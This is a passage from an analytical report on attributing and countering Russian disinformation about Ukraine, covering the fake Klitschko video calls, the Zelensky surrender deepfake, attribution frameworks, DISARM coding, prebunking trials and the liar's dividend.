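| Who directed it? | Orders, contracts, payments, intercepted messages | How high the approval went |

A detector can correctly label a clip AI-generated without identifying the software that made it. A hidden Sora watermark identifies the software, but only narrows the search to Sora's many users. The first publisher is also hard to establish because makers delete their accounts, so the earliest surviving copy may not be the original. Even if investigators find the first uploader, that person could be a contractor, someone hoping to earn money from views, or an enthusiast like the bloggers behind many of the flag videos.

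Investigators can sometimes establish that a government directed a campaign without identifying an AI tool, because the campaign may use only genuine footage with false captions. Officials can also refute a fake without knowing its source, as Ukraine did with the March 2022 surrender video, whose makers nobody has publicly named.

### The false mayor of Kyiv

On 24 June 2022 Franziska Giffey, then mayor of Berlin, had a video call with a man she believed was Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. According to DW's *Vitali Klitschko fake tricks Berlin mayor* (2022), her staff found the first 15 minutes unremarkable. Then the caller brought up Ukrainians trying to get welfare benefits, asked Berlin to help send young men home to fight, and wanted advice on holding a gay pride event in Kyiv. The call broke off, and Ukraine's ambassador confirmed that the caller was not Klitschko. The mayor's office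 tweeted that it was apparently a deepfake.

Other mayors received similar calls that week. Vienna's Michael Ludwig noticed nothing wrong and announced the conversation in a press release, while Madrid's mayor hung up after a few minutes. Budapest's mayor blamed "professional deepfake technology", as Meyer reported in *A faked version of Kyiv leader Klitschko fooled mayors across Europe* (2022).

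Two days after the Berlin call, Daniel Laufer, an investigative journalist with the German public broadcaster ARD, challenged that explanation. He compared five photographs of the call with an interview Klitschko had given a Ukrainian journalist in April. Each photograph matched a frame of the interview, including the facial expression and the background. The photographs also lacked the distortions that a generator tends to leave around a moving head. Laufer suggested that someone had cut up the interview and reassembled the pieces during the call.

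Markus Ullmann of the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, found this analysis convincing and said the makers had probably not used AI. In the BSI podcast *Deepfakes* (2022), he also explained why the mouth movements had not exposed the caller. The caller had asked to speak Russian through an interpreter, and listeners don't expect a speaker's lips to match an interpreter's voice. The real Klitschko would not have needed an interpreter, because he speaks fluent German.

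Stol.it's *Deep Fake*, an early explainer, gave a different account, in which software matched the lip movements in the interview to the caller's speech in real time. Both accounts start from the same interview, so identifying it does not show which is right. The matching faces are some evidence for re-cutting, because a lip-sync model repaints the mouth and would probably have left a difference in at least one of the five photographs. But five photographs cover very little of a call that lasted at least 15 minutes. The BSI had no material of its own to examine, and Ullmann could say little about the sound. The makers therefore probably re-cut real video, but it is unknown whether they used software to change the voice.

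The deepfake label has persisted nonetheless. *Deepfake Klitschko Impersonation Deceives European Mayors* (2022), an entry in the OECD's AI incident database, describes an "unknown actor" using "AI-powered deepfake technology". The OECD marks the summary as AI-generated and says the text does not represent its official views.

Ullmann thought it mattered less whether the call was a deepfake than that officials had fallen for it. That is right for the mayors' security. The invitations to Madrid and Budapest came from a spoofed email address, and a call to Klitschko's office through a known number would have exposed the caller whatever software he used. But the distinction matters for a country that counts AI incidents, because a wrong label inflates the count and may lead a government to buy a detector that would have flagged nothing in genuine frames of Klitschko. Victims also have a reason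 to prefer the wrong label. Florian Gallwitz, a computer science professor, suspected that talk of deepfakes served mainly to hide how clumsy the trick had been.

Two Russian comedians, Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, claimed responsibility for the fake video calls, according to Human Rights Watch's *Fake Video Calls Aim to Harm Ukraine Refugees* (2022). Known as Vovan and Lexus, they have been calling politicians under false names for years. ISD's *Vovan and Lexus* (2022) reports that their show runs on Rutube, a video site owned by Gazprom-Media, which belongs largely to the state energy company. Ullmann said a Gazprom subsidiary paid them well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Playing Telephone* (2024) describes long-running allegations that Russian intelligence helps the pair obtain phone numbers. They deny such ties and say they choose their own targets.

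EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, points out that those targets have consistently been the Kremlin's opponents. This pattern and the state-controlled platform are good evidence that the calls suit the Russian state, but they don't show that anyone ordered them. In 2026 the EEAS and CCD still listed the pair among "unattributed" channels, although their names are publicly known.

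### The attribution framework

*Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment et al., 2026) tests the Information Influence Attribution Framework on Russian campaigns about Ukraine. The CSC and the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga that does not speak for NATO, published the paper in January 2026. The framework, which dates from 2022, sorts evidence by kind and by source. Analysts also assess whether naming someone is lawful and wise.

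| | Open sources | Proprietary sources | Classified sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Domain owners, IP addresses | Platforms' internal records | Intercepted signals, data obtained by warrant |
| Behavioural | Posting times, shares, follows | The same, with fuller platform data | Intercepts, human informants |
| Contextual | Narratives, language, timing, who benefits | Data on suspected links to earlier takedowns | Secret political assessments |
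| Legal and ethical | Lawsuits, research ethics, danger to the investigator | Commercial interests, data protection | Protection of political interests, strategy towards the actor |

Few organisations can fill every box in the table, and most public attributions rely on evidence from the open and proprietary columns. A government can also use the table to tell its allies what type of evidence supports a judgement without revealing the evidence.

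**Technical evidence** means traces such as domain registrations, server addresses and payments. A trace is stronger evidence the rarer it is among innocent people. After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, ISD analysts looked for websites that evaded the ban. They counted a site only if it shared at least two technical features with the known outlets. Some sites used RT's name servers, which direct visitors to a web address, and some sent their traffic data to the same Google Analytics account. An unrelated website would hardly ever have both features, so sharing both is strong evidence of common control.

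Smith and colleagues also examine fondfbr.ru, the website of a foundation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. The foundation published an invented story about Ukraine deporting children to Spain. The site's registration hides the owner's name, its server hosts about 1,700 other sites, and it renews a free security certificate roughly every 90 days. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that all these features appear on harmless sites. If, for example, 60 percent of propaganda sites and 50 percent of ordinary Russian sites used such certificates, finding one would multiply the odds that a site is propaganda by only 1.2. The publicly known link to Prigozhin is much stronger evidence than the certificate.

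Payment records are often the strongest evidence, since payments are harder to disguise than a writing style. But investigators usually need a company's cooperation or a warrant to see them.

**Behavioural evidence** concerns how people spread a message. On 25 April, at least 17 Kremlin-linked outlets reported that Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers had attacked each other. Some cited the state news agency RIA Novosti, which cited the Telegram channel of Andrey Marochko, a known propagandist. But TASS, another state agency, had published the story before Marochko. Three other outlets posted the same text and picture at the same moment.

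The publication times show that Marochko's post could not have been TASS's source, but they do not establish who wrote the story. Marochko might have sent it to TASS privately, and news sites that share a feed also publish identical text simultaneously. Smith and colleagues read the sequence as a sign of central coordination, which is plausible, but they do not rule out these simpler explanations.

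**Contextual evidence** covers what a message claims, when it appears and whom it helps. One example is the Cartier rumour about Olena Zelenska, which the CCD refuted. It began in September 2023 with a video on a private Instagram account, in which a supposed former shop intern showed a receipt. The Italian news site Open later identified the woman as a student from St Petersburg. A YouTube account with no earlier activity reposted the video, and Telegram channels posing as Russian or Ukrainian sources spread it further. Analysts call this process narrative laundering, and the soldier clips spread in much the same way. Contextual evidence is the easiest kind to overrate because a story can benefit the Kremlin without having started there.

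The legal and ethical assessment may lead investigators to withhold an attribution even when the evidence is good. A government may do so to protect an informant. An analyst may decline to name an EU citizen who repeats Kremlin claims, because that is protected speech, but might disclose a direct link to a Russian company. Investigators also have to decide whether to trust attributions made by others. When a platform removes a network and names the country behind it, it usually withholds the technical data, so outsiders cannot check the finding.

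### DISARM

DISARM is a catalogue of about 391 manipulative behaviours, each with a code. It distinguishes tactics, which are an operator's goals, from techniques, which are the means. A procedure is the particular way an operator combines techniques. Analysts tag each step of an operation with the matching code so colleagues elsewhere can compare cases without relying on each other's written descriptions.

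Smith and colleagues apply the codes to a spring 2022 campaign that claimed Poland was about to annex western Ukraine. Its makers used cheap fakes. They forged photographs of Polish army billboards (T0086.003, deceptively edited images) and cut a speech by Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, about friendship without borders so that it sounded like a territorial claim (T0087.002, deceptively edited video, and T0023.001, reframed context). They also put the BBC's logo on a video about a forged invasion order and circulated it in Russian, French, Italian, Turkish and Czech (T0101, localised content).

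The catalogue is useful for comparing operations and noticing when an operator changes methods, but less useful for identifying operators. Smith and colleagues write that repeated techniques allow "fingerprinting", but also that the behaviours in influence operations are often highly generic. Several Russian operations forge BBC reports, for example, which anyone could do. An unusual combination of codes that recurs over many incidents could suggest a common operator. But a skilled imitator could copy it, and the codes alone are weak evidence of who gave the orders.

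### Degrees of confidence and of state responsibility

Officials who use the same word for their confidence may have different probabilities in mind. Of the five scales Smith and colleagues compare, the one developed for the framework at Lund University calls 40 to 59 percent moderate confidence, 60 to 79 percent high, and 80 percent or more very high. STIX, a standard format for exchanging data on threats, calls 80 percent and above "high". Smith and colleagues refer to these grades as confidence intervals, but they are analysts' judgements, not statistical intervals calculated from samples. A reader therefore needs to know which scale the analysts used and what would change their minds.

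"Russia did it" can also mean several things. For that reason the framework borrows a scale that Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks in 2012.

| Stage | The state's part | Evidence that would support the label |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Helps to stop the operation | Cooperation with the victims |
| Prohibited but inadequate | Wants to stop it but lacks the laws or skills | Failed or missing enforcement |
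| Ignored | Knows and takes no official action | Knowledge without action |
| Encouraged | Approves as a matter of policy while others run it | Officials endorse or repeat the claims |
| Shaped | Gives some support, such as informal coordination | The claims change as the official line changes |
| Coordinated | Coordinates outsiders and helps them, often secretly | Shared information, contracts, technical help |
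| Ordered | Has proxies do it on its behalf | Proof of command |
| Rogue-conducted | Officials run it without government approval | Proof that nobody sanctioned it |
| Executed | Runs it directly with its own staff | Official control and resources |
| Integrated | Runs it directly, in a very similar way | Official control and resources |

The lower end of the scale suits cyberattacks better than propaganda. Many countries expect one another to stop hackers on their territory, but a democracy has no general duty to stop its citizens from spreading misleading opinions about a foreign war. The middle stages are more useful for propaganda because they let an official say that the Russian state supported an operation without claiming that the Kremlin commanded it. They also help officials match the response to the finding. Smith and colleagues suggest a diplomatic protest for state-shaped activity,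 and sanctions or legal action for operations integrated into the state.

### The corruption campaign

The framework's fullest test is a campaign accusing Ukraine's leaders of corruption. The CSC and the Ukrainian analytics firm Osavul collected more than 130,000 Ukrainian- and Russian-language messages about corruption between July and December 2023. They found 86 incidents they judged to be pro-Kremlin, each a cluster of at least six messages on one theme. Common claims were that Zelensky covers up corruption and that Ukraine resells Western weapons. Among the sources of all the collected messages, 418 had taken part in earlier information operations, 462 had direct Russian affiliations and 223 were bots, though these groups may overlap.

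The technical evidence showed that channels were working together. In a subset of 50 incidents, several Telegram channels reposted the same content within one to three minutes. Many of the posts came from one channel, Politika Strany, and channels imitating local Ukrainian media forwarded them. Smith and colleagues rated this evidence moderate to high, but it does not establish who was in charge, because automatic reposting by like-minded channels could produce the same timing.

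Behavioural evidence linked the campaign to Russian organisers. In one incident, 11 accounts left 19 nearly identical comments on the pages of Ukrainian media such as TSN and Hromadske, accusing Zelensky and the United States of profiting from military aid. The wording matched templates from Digital Army of Russia, a Telegram channel that gives its followers texts and instructions for posting them. This match, together with the false Ukrainian identities, received a high rating. The match is the most specific clue in the case, though it concerns only 19 comments.

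The contextual evidence, which also received a high rating, supplied a motive. Messages about corruption surged after Zelensky's visit to Washington in December 2023, when American aid was under scrutiny, and Russian state media carried similar accusations.

Smith and colleagues concluded with high confidence, which they put at 80 percent or more, that the operation was "state-shaped to state-coordinated". On Lund's scale, that level of confidence would be "very high". They acknowledged that they had no payment records or contracts, and that some of the people spreading the claims were not working for Russia or did not know whom they were helping. Their conclusions describe the operation as between state-shaped and "state-directed", a term that does not appear on the scale.

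The evidence supports the lower half of the verdict well. The upper half is doubtful, because Smith and colleagues say that much of the evidence for state coordination, such as contracts or technical help, may be visible only in proprietary data. They infer state support from the campaign's bots and infrastructure, but don't show who paid for them.

The verdict also depends on the kinds of evidence being more independent than they are. Analysts chose the 86 incidents partly because the claims matched the Kremlin's line, then counted that match as contextual evidence, so they were very likely to find it. A fairer test would begin with all the clusters about corruption, including those started by Ukrainian journalists and opposition politicians, and ask analysts who did not know the sources to sort them.

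Every case in the report is Russian, so the framework might be good at confirming Russian involvement but poor at ruling it out. Testing it on cases like the war-themed YouTube network that DFRLab found, which seemed to exist to get views, would show how often it wrongly attributes fakes made for money to a state.

### The four layers

EEAS and CCD classify the channels that spread Russian messages by whether each channel operates openly and whether investigators have attributed it to the state.

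- **Official state channels** are open and attributed. Examples are the Foreign Ministry's accounts and Dmitry Medvedev's Telegram channel.
- **State-controlled outlets** are also open and attributed. They include RT, TASS and RIA Novosti.
- **State-linked channels** hide their connection, but investigators have attributed them. Ukraine's security service has linked Rezident to a centre of the GRU, Russian military intelligence.
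- **State-aligned channels** are covert and unattributed. They consistently follow the same line, but nobody has proved that the state funds them.

Russia's open channels usually set the message and its covert ones adapt it. In a common sequence, Russia's foreign intelligence service publishes an accusation citing anonymous sources, TASS repeats it, and less visible channels translate it for different countries. A covert channel can also plant a story that state media then report.

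Each of the four layers describes a channel's standing relationship with the state, while each stage on Healey's scale describes the state's part in one operation. A state-linked channel can publish a story that nobody ordered, and a channel in the aligned layer may receive an order that investigators never see. The publisher's layer is therefore evidence of who directed a clip, but it doesn't prove who did.

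The boundary between the two covert layers depends on what investigators have proved, and EEAS and CCD do not draw it consistently. They place the Doppelganger operation in the state-linked layer because the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under EU sanctions, runs it. Yet they place Undercut, a video operation they attribute to the same company, in the unattributed layer. They also put Storm-1516 there, although they report that a GRU unit at least partly coordinates it. A reader who relied on the chart alone would underestimate what investigators know about Undercut and Storm-1516.

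EEAS and CCD also use the term "information manipulation set" for the accounts, tools and habits that seem to belong to one operator. Storm-1516 and Overload are two such sets. Analysts can study a set, add new incidents to it, warn the public and ask platforms to act without knowing who the operator is.

### Speed, proof and lawsuits

In March 2022 Vovan and Lexus also tricked British ministers. Ben Wallace, the defence secretary, ended a call on 17 March with a man posing as Ukraine's prime minister. By the following Monday the British prime minister's office said it believed Russian state actors were responsible, according to Firstpost's *UK ministers receive prank calls from Russia*. The quick accusation warned other ministers and made the video less useful to whoever released it. But the pair denied the connection, and the public evidence still does not show that the state directed them.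 By contrast, Britain took six months to name two GRU officers for the 2018 Novichok poisoning in Salisbury, and could then publish a detailed case.

Ukrainians and their allies disagree about how much proof is enough. In *Russia's War Beyond the Battlefield* (Kaňuchová, 2026), Mykola Balaban, deputy head of the CSC, reports that Western colleagues sometimes say Ukrainians do not think clearly because they are part of the war. Those colleagues worry about mistaking legitimate political debate for a hostile operation. Balaban thinks the joint report showed that the two approaches can be combined, but says attribution methods must evolve as quickly as Russian techniques.

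Officials can avoid part of the conflict by answering the four questions separately. Berlin could have announced the same afternoon that the caller was not Klitschko, which the ambassador had confirmed, and said that it did not yet know how the caller had impersonated him. Nobody's safety depended on calling it a deepfake. Naming a government is different because it may lead to retaliation, sanctions or a court case, and a later correction will rarely undo the damage.

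Smith and colleagues expect organisations connected to Russia's influence apparatus to increasingly sue people who expose them or regulators who restrict them. Even a lawsuit that fails can take a small organisation time and money to fight. Courts already hear disputes over alleged Russian ties in other settings. A judgment on Gesetze Bayern (2024), Bavaria's legal database, concerns an official who sued a public broadcaster after one of its programmes asked about contacts between the official and Russian intelligence.

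When an accusation may lead to a lawsuit, accusers have reason to prefer evidence they can show a judge. An intercepted message may convince a minister but be too secret to use in court. Smith and colleagues recommend that every major public claim include a confidence range, the kinds of evidence behind it and an explanation of the gaps. They also want to let vetted investigators query platform and advertising records in secure facilities. They call for legal guidance and better tools for the journalists and NGOs who supply much of the open evidence in Ukrainian cases.

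## Warning, denial and correction in public

The best-known fake of the war was a video of President Zelensky ordering surrender. Ukraine warned the public about such a video two weeks before it appeared and denied it the day it came out.

### From the warning to the removals

On 2 March 2022, a week into the invasion, the CSC posted a warning on Facebook. *Purported Deepfake of Ukrainian President Zelensky Aired on Television Station Website* (Hendrix, 2022) reports that it told soldiers and civilians not to believe any video in which Zelensky announced a surrender. The Decoder's *Possible Zelenskyy Deepfake* quotes the CSC's prediction that such a video would be "almost indistinguishable" from a real one. Roman Osadchuk of DFRLab told CyberScoop that soldiers passed similar warnings to one another on Telegram that day (*Zelenskyy deepfake crude, but still might be a harbinger of dangers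 ahead*, 2022). Detector Media's *Zelensky said it was difficult to be president and announced Ukraine's capitulation* notes that the SSU also warned of such fakes.

Hackers were already spreading the same message in writing. Dubov (2022), in *The War in Cyberspace*, records that on 3 March they posted a call to lay down arms on local community websites in the Odesa region. On 14 March, hackers used the Zhytomyr city council's website to tell residents to evacuate at once and not resist. They had copied the text from an earlier attack on Zaporizhzhia and left that city's name in it.

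On 16 March the news ticker on the television channel Ukraine 24 carried a false message that Zelensky had tried to take Donbas, failed and fled Kyiv. A recording shows it at about 12:30, according to the Ukrainska Pravda story *"Zelenskyy surrender" statement appears on live TV, President reacts* (Petrenko, 2022). The channel announced that hackers had broken into the ticker and a news website, and reminded viewers that it had warned them about this several times. The story, time-stamped 12:59, already quotes the president's reply, a short video on Telegram. He called the message a "childish provocation" and said that Russian soldiers were the ones who should put down their weapons and go home.

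This means the president answered at most half an hour after 12:30, if the ticker had not been running for long before then and the newspaper did not add the reply later under the old time stamp.

It is harder to tell when the deepfake appeared. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* found it on a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel called Operational. The file's metadata gave a creation time two hours before the upload, but neither account gives the hour of the upload. Petrenko's story doesn't mention a fake video, and Detector Media says the ticker came first. Zelensky may have been answering the ticker, and if so, many people could have seen his denial before the deepfake. Most foreign reports treated his message as a reply to the deepfake.

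The ticker and the deepfake probably came from the same operation. According to siliconindia's *Impact of Information Operations in Russia-Ukraine Crisis*, the security company Mandiant found that the text on the hacked website matched the ticker. The picture beside it seemed to be a screenshot from the deepfake.

The video lasted about a minute and circulated on VKontakte and Telegram. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed it the same day, according to Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022), but Twitter left up copies that people had posted to expose it. Different versions still got hundreds of thousands of views, the Houston television station KHOU reported. Some Russian commenters accepted both videos as real, and DFRLab quotes their theory that Zelensky had posted the surrender in desperation and then changed his mind.

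### Why this was an easy case

Sam Gregory of Witness, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights, told CyberScoop that the video was a best-case scenario for detecting a deepfake because it was poorly made, the government had given advance warning, the target was famous and platforms could easily recognise it. The head sat badly on a motionless body, the light on the face didn't match the rest, and Ukrainians noticed that the accent was wrong.

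The real Zelensky was also alive, free and able to film himself, and most of his audience wanted to believe him. The same advantages helped in July 2022, when hackers interrupted music on two radio stations at around 1 p.m. to announce that he was in intensive care. He replied from his office that day, saying he was "healthier than ever", according to The Record's *Ukrainian radio broadcaster hacked to spread fake news about Zelensky’s health*. A prisoner of war or a general cut off at the front could not have replied this way.

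Because all these advantages were present at once, the case can't show how much each contributed. Several experts credited the warning of 2 March, but Ukrainians mocked the video for its picture and sound, which they could have done without a warning. Hetzner and Kahn (2022), in *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake*, wrote that the video fooled nobody, but they cited no survey of viewers.

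Telling soldiers to disbelieve every surrender video also meant that Ukraine's government could no longer order a real surrender by video. Its leaders had no plan to surrender, so they lost nothing. A ministry could not issue an equally sweeping warning about evacuation notices, because it will need people to believe some of them.

### Who made it

No one has publicly identified the video's maker. Ukraine 24 blamed "enemy hackers", and Dubov attributes the attack to Russia without naming a unit or a person. He treats it as part of a wider campaign on 16 and 17 March that hit more than a dozen Ukrainian information sites.

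One part of that campaign has a more specific attribution. On 17 March, hackers altered an advertising network so that partner websites showed Russian military symbols instead of adverts. The Security Service of Ukraine (2022) found that the attackers had written all the code themselves and set the images to appear at 16:00:01. It said some elements already pointed to Russia's special services. This preliminary finding concerns a separate attack a day after the deepfake and does not establish who made the deepfake.

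On 16 March Mandiant also found data-destroying software in a Ukrainian organisation, set to run about three hours before Zelensky was due to address the US Congress. The CyberWire's *Ukraine at D+84* (2022), which summarises Mandiant's report, does not attribute either operation. The shared date is weak evidence that the same people were behind both, since Ukraine was under attack every day.

### Prebunking, debunking and silence

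Before a fake appears, officials can warn people about it. Afterwards they can refute it or ignore it.

Prebunking is based on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s while looking for a "vaccine for brainwash" for American troops, according to RUSI's *Fighting Disinformation in a Dangerous Year*. A prebunk warns people that someone will try to manipulate them, shows them a weakened example and explains what is wrong with it. The CSC's warning prebunked one specific claim. Other prebunks teach people to recognise a manipulation technique, such as quoting out of context, in the hope that they will spot it in stories nobody predicted.

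Predicting a claim works only if the prediction is right. A warning about a fake that never appears spreads the rumour itself, and a warning about a claim that turns out to be true damages the source's credibility. Advice on spotting visual flaws goes out of date. CyberScoop reports that experts once told the public to look for faces that didn't blink, and the makers of fakes then added blinking. Molfar still listed unnatural blinking as a sign of a fake in May 2026, according to Euromaidan Press. Its other advice should last longer. It told people to distrust "no-names", soldiers who give no name, post or unit, because AI can generate a face but not an identity that someone can check.

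Prebunking can also make people distrust everything. The Cork researchers suspected that Ukraine's own educational deepfakes had done this.

An advantage of debunking is that officials know what they are answering. It works best when it replaces the false story with a true one, as when the CCD answered the Cartier rumour by showing that Olena Zelenska had been in Canada. But people often keep reasoning from a false claim after accepting the correction. A debunk also introduces the fake to people who had never heard of it, so it is not worth issuing if the fake has reached 500 people and the denial will reach 500,000.

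Silence suits that case, but not one where a claim has already reached the people who could act on it, since they may take the lack of an answer as confirmation. A claim that concerns their safety, such as a false evacuation time, also needs an answer, even if only one village has seen it. Center for Civilians in Conflict's *When Words Become Weapons* describes false information about evacuation times and places that spread among civilians who were deciding how to leave areas under bombardment.

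### What the prebunking trials measured

The largest trial in Ukraine ran in July 2024. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Disinformation in Ukraine* describes three video adverts, made with Google and its research unit Jigsaw, about emotional manipulation, taking information out of context and astroturfing (faking grassroots opinion). The videos used humour, local influencers and family conversations in kitchens. Partners included the CCD, StopFake, VoxUkraine and Detector Media. Randomised surveys on YouTube and Meta's platforms then asked people to recognise the technique in a manipulative headline.

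Viewers did 8.7 percent better on average, and 17.8 percent better after the astroturfing video. Moonshot, which ran the campaign, achieved gains of 5.4 percent in Germany, 1.8 percent in Indonesia and 1.5 percent across five EU countries in earlier campaigns with Google. Moonshot does not say how many people answered the surveys or what share recognised the techniques without seeing a video. It is also unclear whether 8.7 percent means percentage points. If it is a relative gain on a starting score of 50 percent, viewers improved by only about four points. The claim that the campaign improved the skills of 495,000 Ukrainians is an extrapolation from the surveys to everyone the adverts reached.

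A British trial found a bigger effect and was reported in much more detail. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed Instagram users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. The video used the headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as a weakened example of the technique. Between one and ten days later, a two-option poll asked users about another invented headline. Of those who had seen the video, 59.6 percent correctly identified emotional manipulation, compared with 38.2 percent of the control group. Each group gave 403 answers, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was 14.6 to 28 points. Five months later the gap was still 22 points.

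The groups were probably not comparable, though. Instagram's advertising system doesn't allow true random assignment, and the researchers polled only those treated users who had watched at least half the video. To get 403 answers, they targeted 188,137 people in the control group but only 45,285 in the treatment group, so treated users were about four times as likely to answer. People who watch an advert about manipulation and then answer a poll about it may well have been better at the task already. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge the selection problem but think the bias in answering the poll was the same in both groups, which these figures make doubtful. They also cite an earlier randomised trial on YouTube, which found a gain of 5 to 10 percent. That is closer to the Ukrainian result and probably more accurate.

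The poll's second weakness, which matters more in a war, is that it tested only one headline, and that headline was manipulative. Someone who suspected emotional manipulation everywhere would have answered correctly. A prebunk should improve discernment, the gap between how readily people believe true items and how readily they believe false ones. A warning that cut belief in fakes from 40 to 20 percent and belief in real videos from 80 to 60 percent would leave discernment unchanged. If real clips outnumbered fakes by 49 to 1, as in the earlier monitoring example, it would prevent 49 true beliefs for every false one.

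Van der Linden and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which inoculation improved discernment without making people unduly sceptical of credible content. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, a study of Sudan, cites criticism that inoculation games made players more sceptical in general rather than more discerning. Which effect occurs may depend on how much people already distrusted the media, which neither the Ukrainian nor the British campaign tested.

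Few trials have used soldiers. In a survey experiment with 618 Czech police and army officers, researchers found no effect of prebunking on how accurate the officers thought the information was. Judging accuracy is harder than naming a manipulation technique, and closer to what an army needs its troops to do. A military that wants to copy the Ukrainian campaign would benefit from first running a similar test on its own troops, with genuine clips included.

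### How late is too late

Euromaidan Press writes that AI-generated lies spread in seconds, while human fact-checkers publish refutations hours or days later. Molfar calls this gap "structural". The claim is given without measurements, and the delay varied widely in three well-known Ukrainian cases.

| Fake | First answer | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender ticker, March 2022 | Zelensky, by video | Half an hour or less |
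| Zelensky in intensive care, July 2022 | Zelensky, by video | Later the same day |
| General Zaluzhnyi calling for a coup, November 2023 | CCD | The next day |

If a fake's remaining audience halves every six hours, a denial after 30 minutes comes before 94 percent of the eventual views, while a denial after 24 hours comes before 6 percent. The six-hour figure is invented, and a clip that fake accounts push for a week would leave more time. Still, if views decline in almost any similar way, a rough but correct denial in the first hour is more useful than a thorough one the next day.

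A famous person falsely shown surrendering can deny it quickly because he already knows it didn't happen. Denying a fake that features an invented soldier takes longer because someone has to establish that the soldier doesn't exist. Officials can reduce that delay by agreeing in advance who may publish a denial without clearance and which facts they need first.

Gnomon Wise's *Prebunking Disinformation* summarises research that found late corrections less effective than early ones, but it gives no figures. There is little sign that denials reach as many people as fakes do. Mohamed reports that Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, considers the small audience for its corrections its most important barrier. Beam Reports also finds that people are slow to give up something they remember seeing. For Ukraine, the published figures cover only views of fakes, not views of denials.

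Even a fast denial cannot reach some audiences. DFRLab pointed out in its study of the Ukrainian response that Ukrainians in occupied territory are cut off from reliable information.

### The liar's dividend

Every well-known fake makes it easier to dismiss a genuine recording. After the surrender video, Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley, said some people might wonder whether Zelensky was real the next time he appeared on television. Gregory worried that once a person caught on tape calls the recording fake, journalists have to prove it is genuine.

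Public denial doesn't always work. Mohamed compared the 80 to 100 or so most-liked comments on posts about recordings from Sudan's civil war. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol falsely claimed that a leaked recording of a conversation he took part in was an AI fake. Of 105 comments on his denial, 91.4 percent expressed distrust and 1.9 percent believed him. Many commenters pointed to inside jokes and overlapping voices that they thought AI could not produce.

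Commenters also mostly distrusted a recording that really was AI-generated, in which the army's commander appeared to order attacks on civilians. Of 106 comments, 82.1 percent rejected the post and 9.4 percent accepted it. But only about a tenth of the reasons for rejection mentioned AI, while 37 percent concerned the person who had posted it. Some commenters accepted the recording and defended the general. Mohamed concludes that people were judging by loyalty and reputation, so a fake that agreed with their politics could well have deceived them. The sample is small, and people who comment on a political post on X do not represent the Sudanese public, but the finding suggests that high rates of disbelief are a poor measure of skill at detecting fakes.

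Experiments on American adults by Schiff and colleagues, which Mohamed's study draws on, also suggest that the tactic has limits. Dismissing a scandal as misinformation helped politicians keep support when the evidence was a written report, but made little difference when the evidence was video. Convincing fake video has since become cheap to make, so real video may now be easier to dismiss.

The third Sudanese case is the most worrying for a country that relies on its leader to deny fakes in person. Army supporters spread a story that Hemedti, who commands the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that every video of him was AI-generated or showed a double. Beam Reports surveyed 378 people who had heard this story and then seen a video of him, and only 52.6 percent believed the video was real. Hemedti was alive and on camera, as Zelensky had been in March 2022, but much of his audience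 hoped he was dead.

Mohamed calls genuine material that the public wrongly takes for AI a "perceived deepfake". Unlike the liar's dividend, which requires someone who lies to protect himself, a perceived deepfake requires only an audience that dislikes what it sees. Many of the Twitter users in the Cork study who called real war footage fake were reacting in this way. They need a different remedy, because exposing a liar does not help people who were not relying on one.

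Governments can also exploit the liar's dividend by dismissing real footage as fake. When a video shows recruitment officers beating a man, some people will readily believe an official who calls it a Russian fake. But if the video proves genuine, the government will find it harder to debunk the next fake. Saying "we are checking" delays the answer by a few hours but avoids this problem.

### When the bad news is partly true

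The surrender video contradicted what Ukrainians could see around them, but the fake clips from Pokrovsk in November 2025 exaggerated a real danger. Russian forces were closing in, and the clips portrayed the situation as a collapse. An exaggeration only has to sow doubt or fear, which Andy Carvin of DFRLab, quoted in TIME, says is much easier than changing people's minds.

The same pattern appeared without AI during Ukraine's loss of Avdiivka in February 2024. As Ukrainian troops withdrew, hackers broke into Ukrainska Pravda, Liga.net, Apostrof and Telegraf and published claims that Russia had defeated "elite" Ukrainian units there, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian hackers target Ukrainian media as Ukrainian forces withdraw from Avdiivka* (2024). The withdrawal was real, and the stories appeared on outlets that Ukrainians used to check such news. Ukrainska Pravda also lost access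 to its X account, so it could not immediately correct the false posts there. Ukraine's cybersecurity agency blamed a Russian group but did not say which, The Record reported.

Secrecy makes such claims hard to refute. Armies at war conceal losses, positions and planned withdrawals because the enemy would use the information. A government that does not publish its losses can answer a false figure only by revealing the true one or by asking people to trust it, and the fake was meant to undermine that trust. The story that hackers had obtained Ukraine's real casualty figures exploited this problem.

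A careful answer separates three statements that a hurried official is likely to run together:

- **"This video is AI-generated."** Analysts can show the evidence, and later events won't change it.
- **"There has been no mass surrender."** Commanders can check this, but it is true only as of a certain hour, and the statement should give that hour.
- **"The town is holding."** This may be secret, uncertain or false by the weekend.

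In 2022, Ukraine 24 could safely announce that no one was going to surrender. Repeating that claim during the battle for Pokrovsk would have been rash, because some soldiers surrender in any long battle and a single genuine video would have disproved it. Ukraine instead denied a mass surrender, which was a claim it could defend. But that denial leaves people wondering how bad the situation is, and if the government doesn't tell them, some will turn to whoever does.

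Officials have a few ways to narrow the gap, each with a drawback. They can say that they are withholding something and when they expect to release it, but this alerts the enemy that there is something to look for. They can let journalists talk to soldiers, whose accounts are credible because the army did not write them, but some of what the soldiers say will be unwelcome. Or they can confirm a retreat soon after the troops are safe, which hurts morale that day but means that people hear it first from their own side. The prebunking trials don't help here, because a person trained to distrust frightening headlines would have distrusted an accurate report that Avdiivka had fallen.

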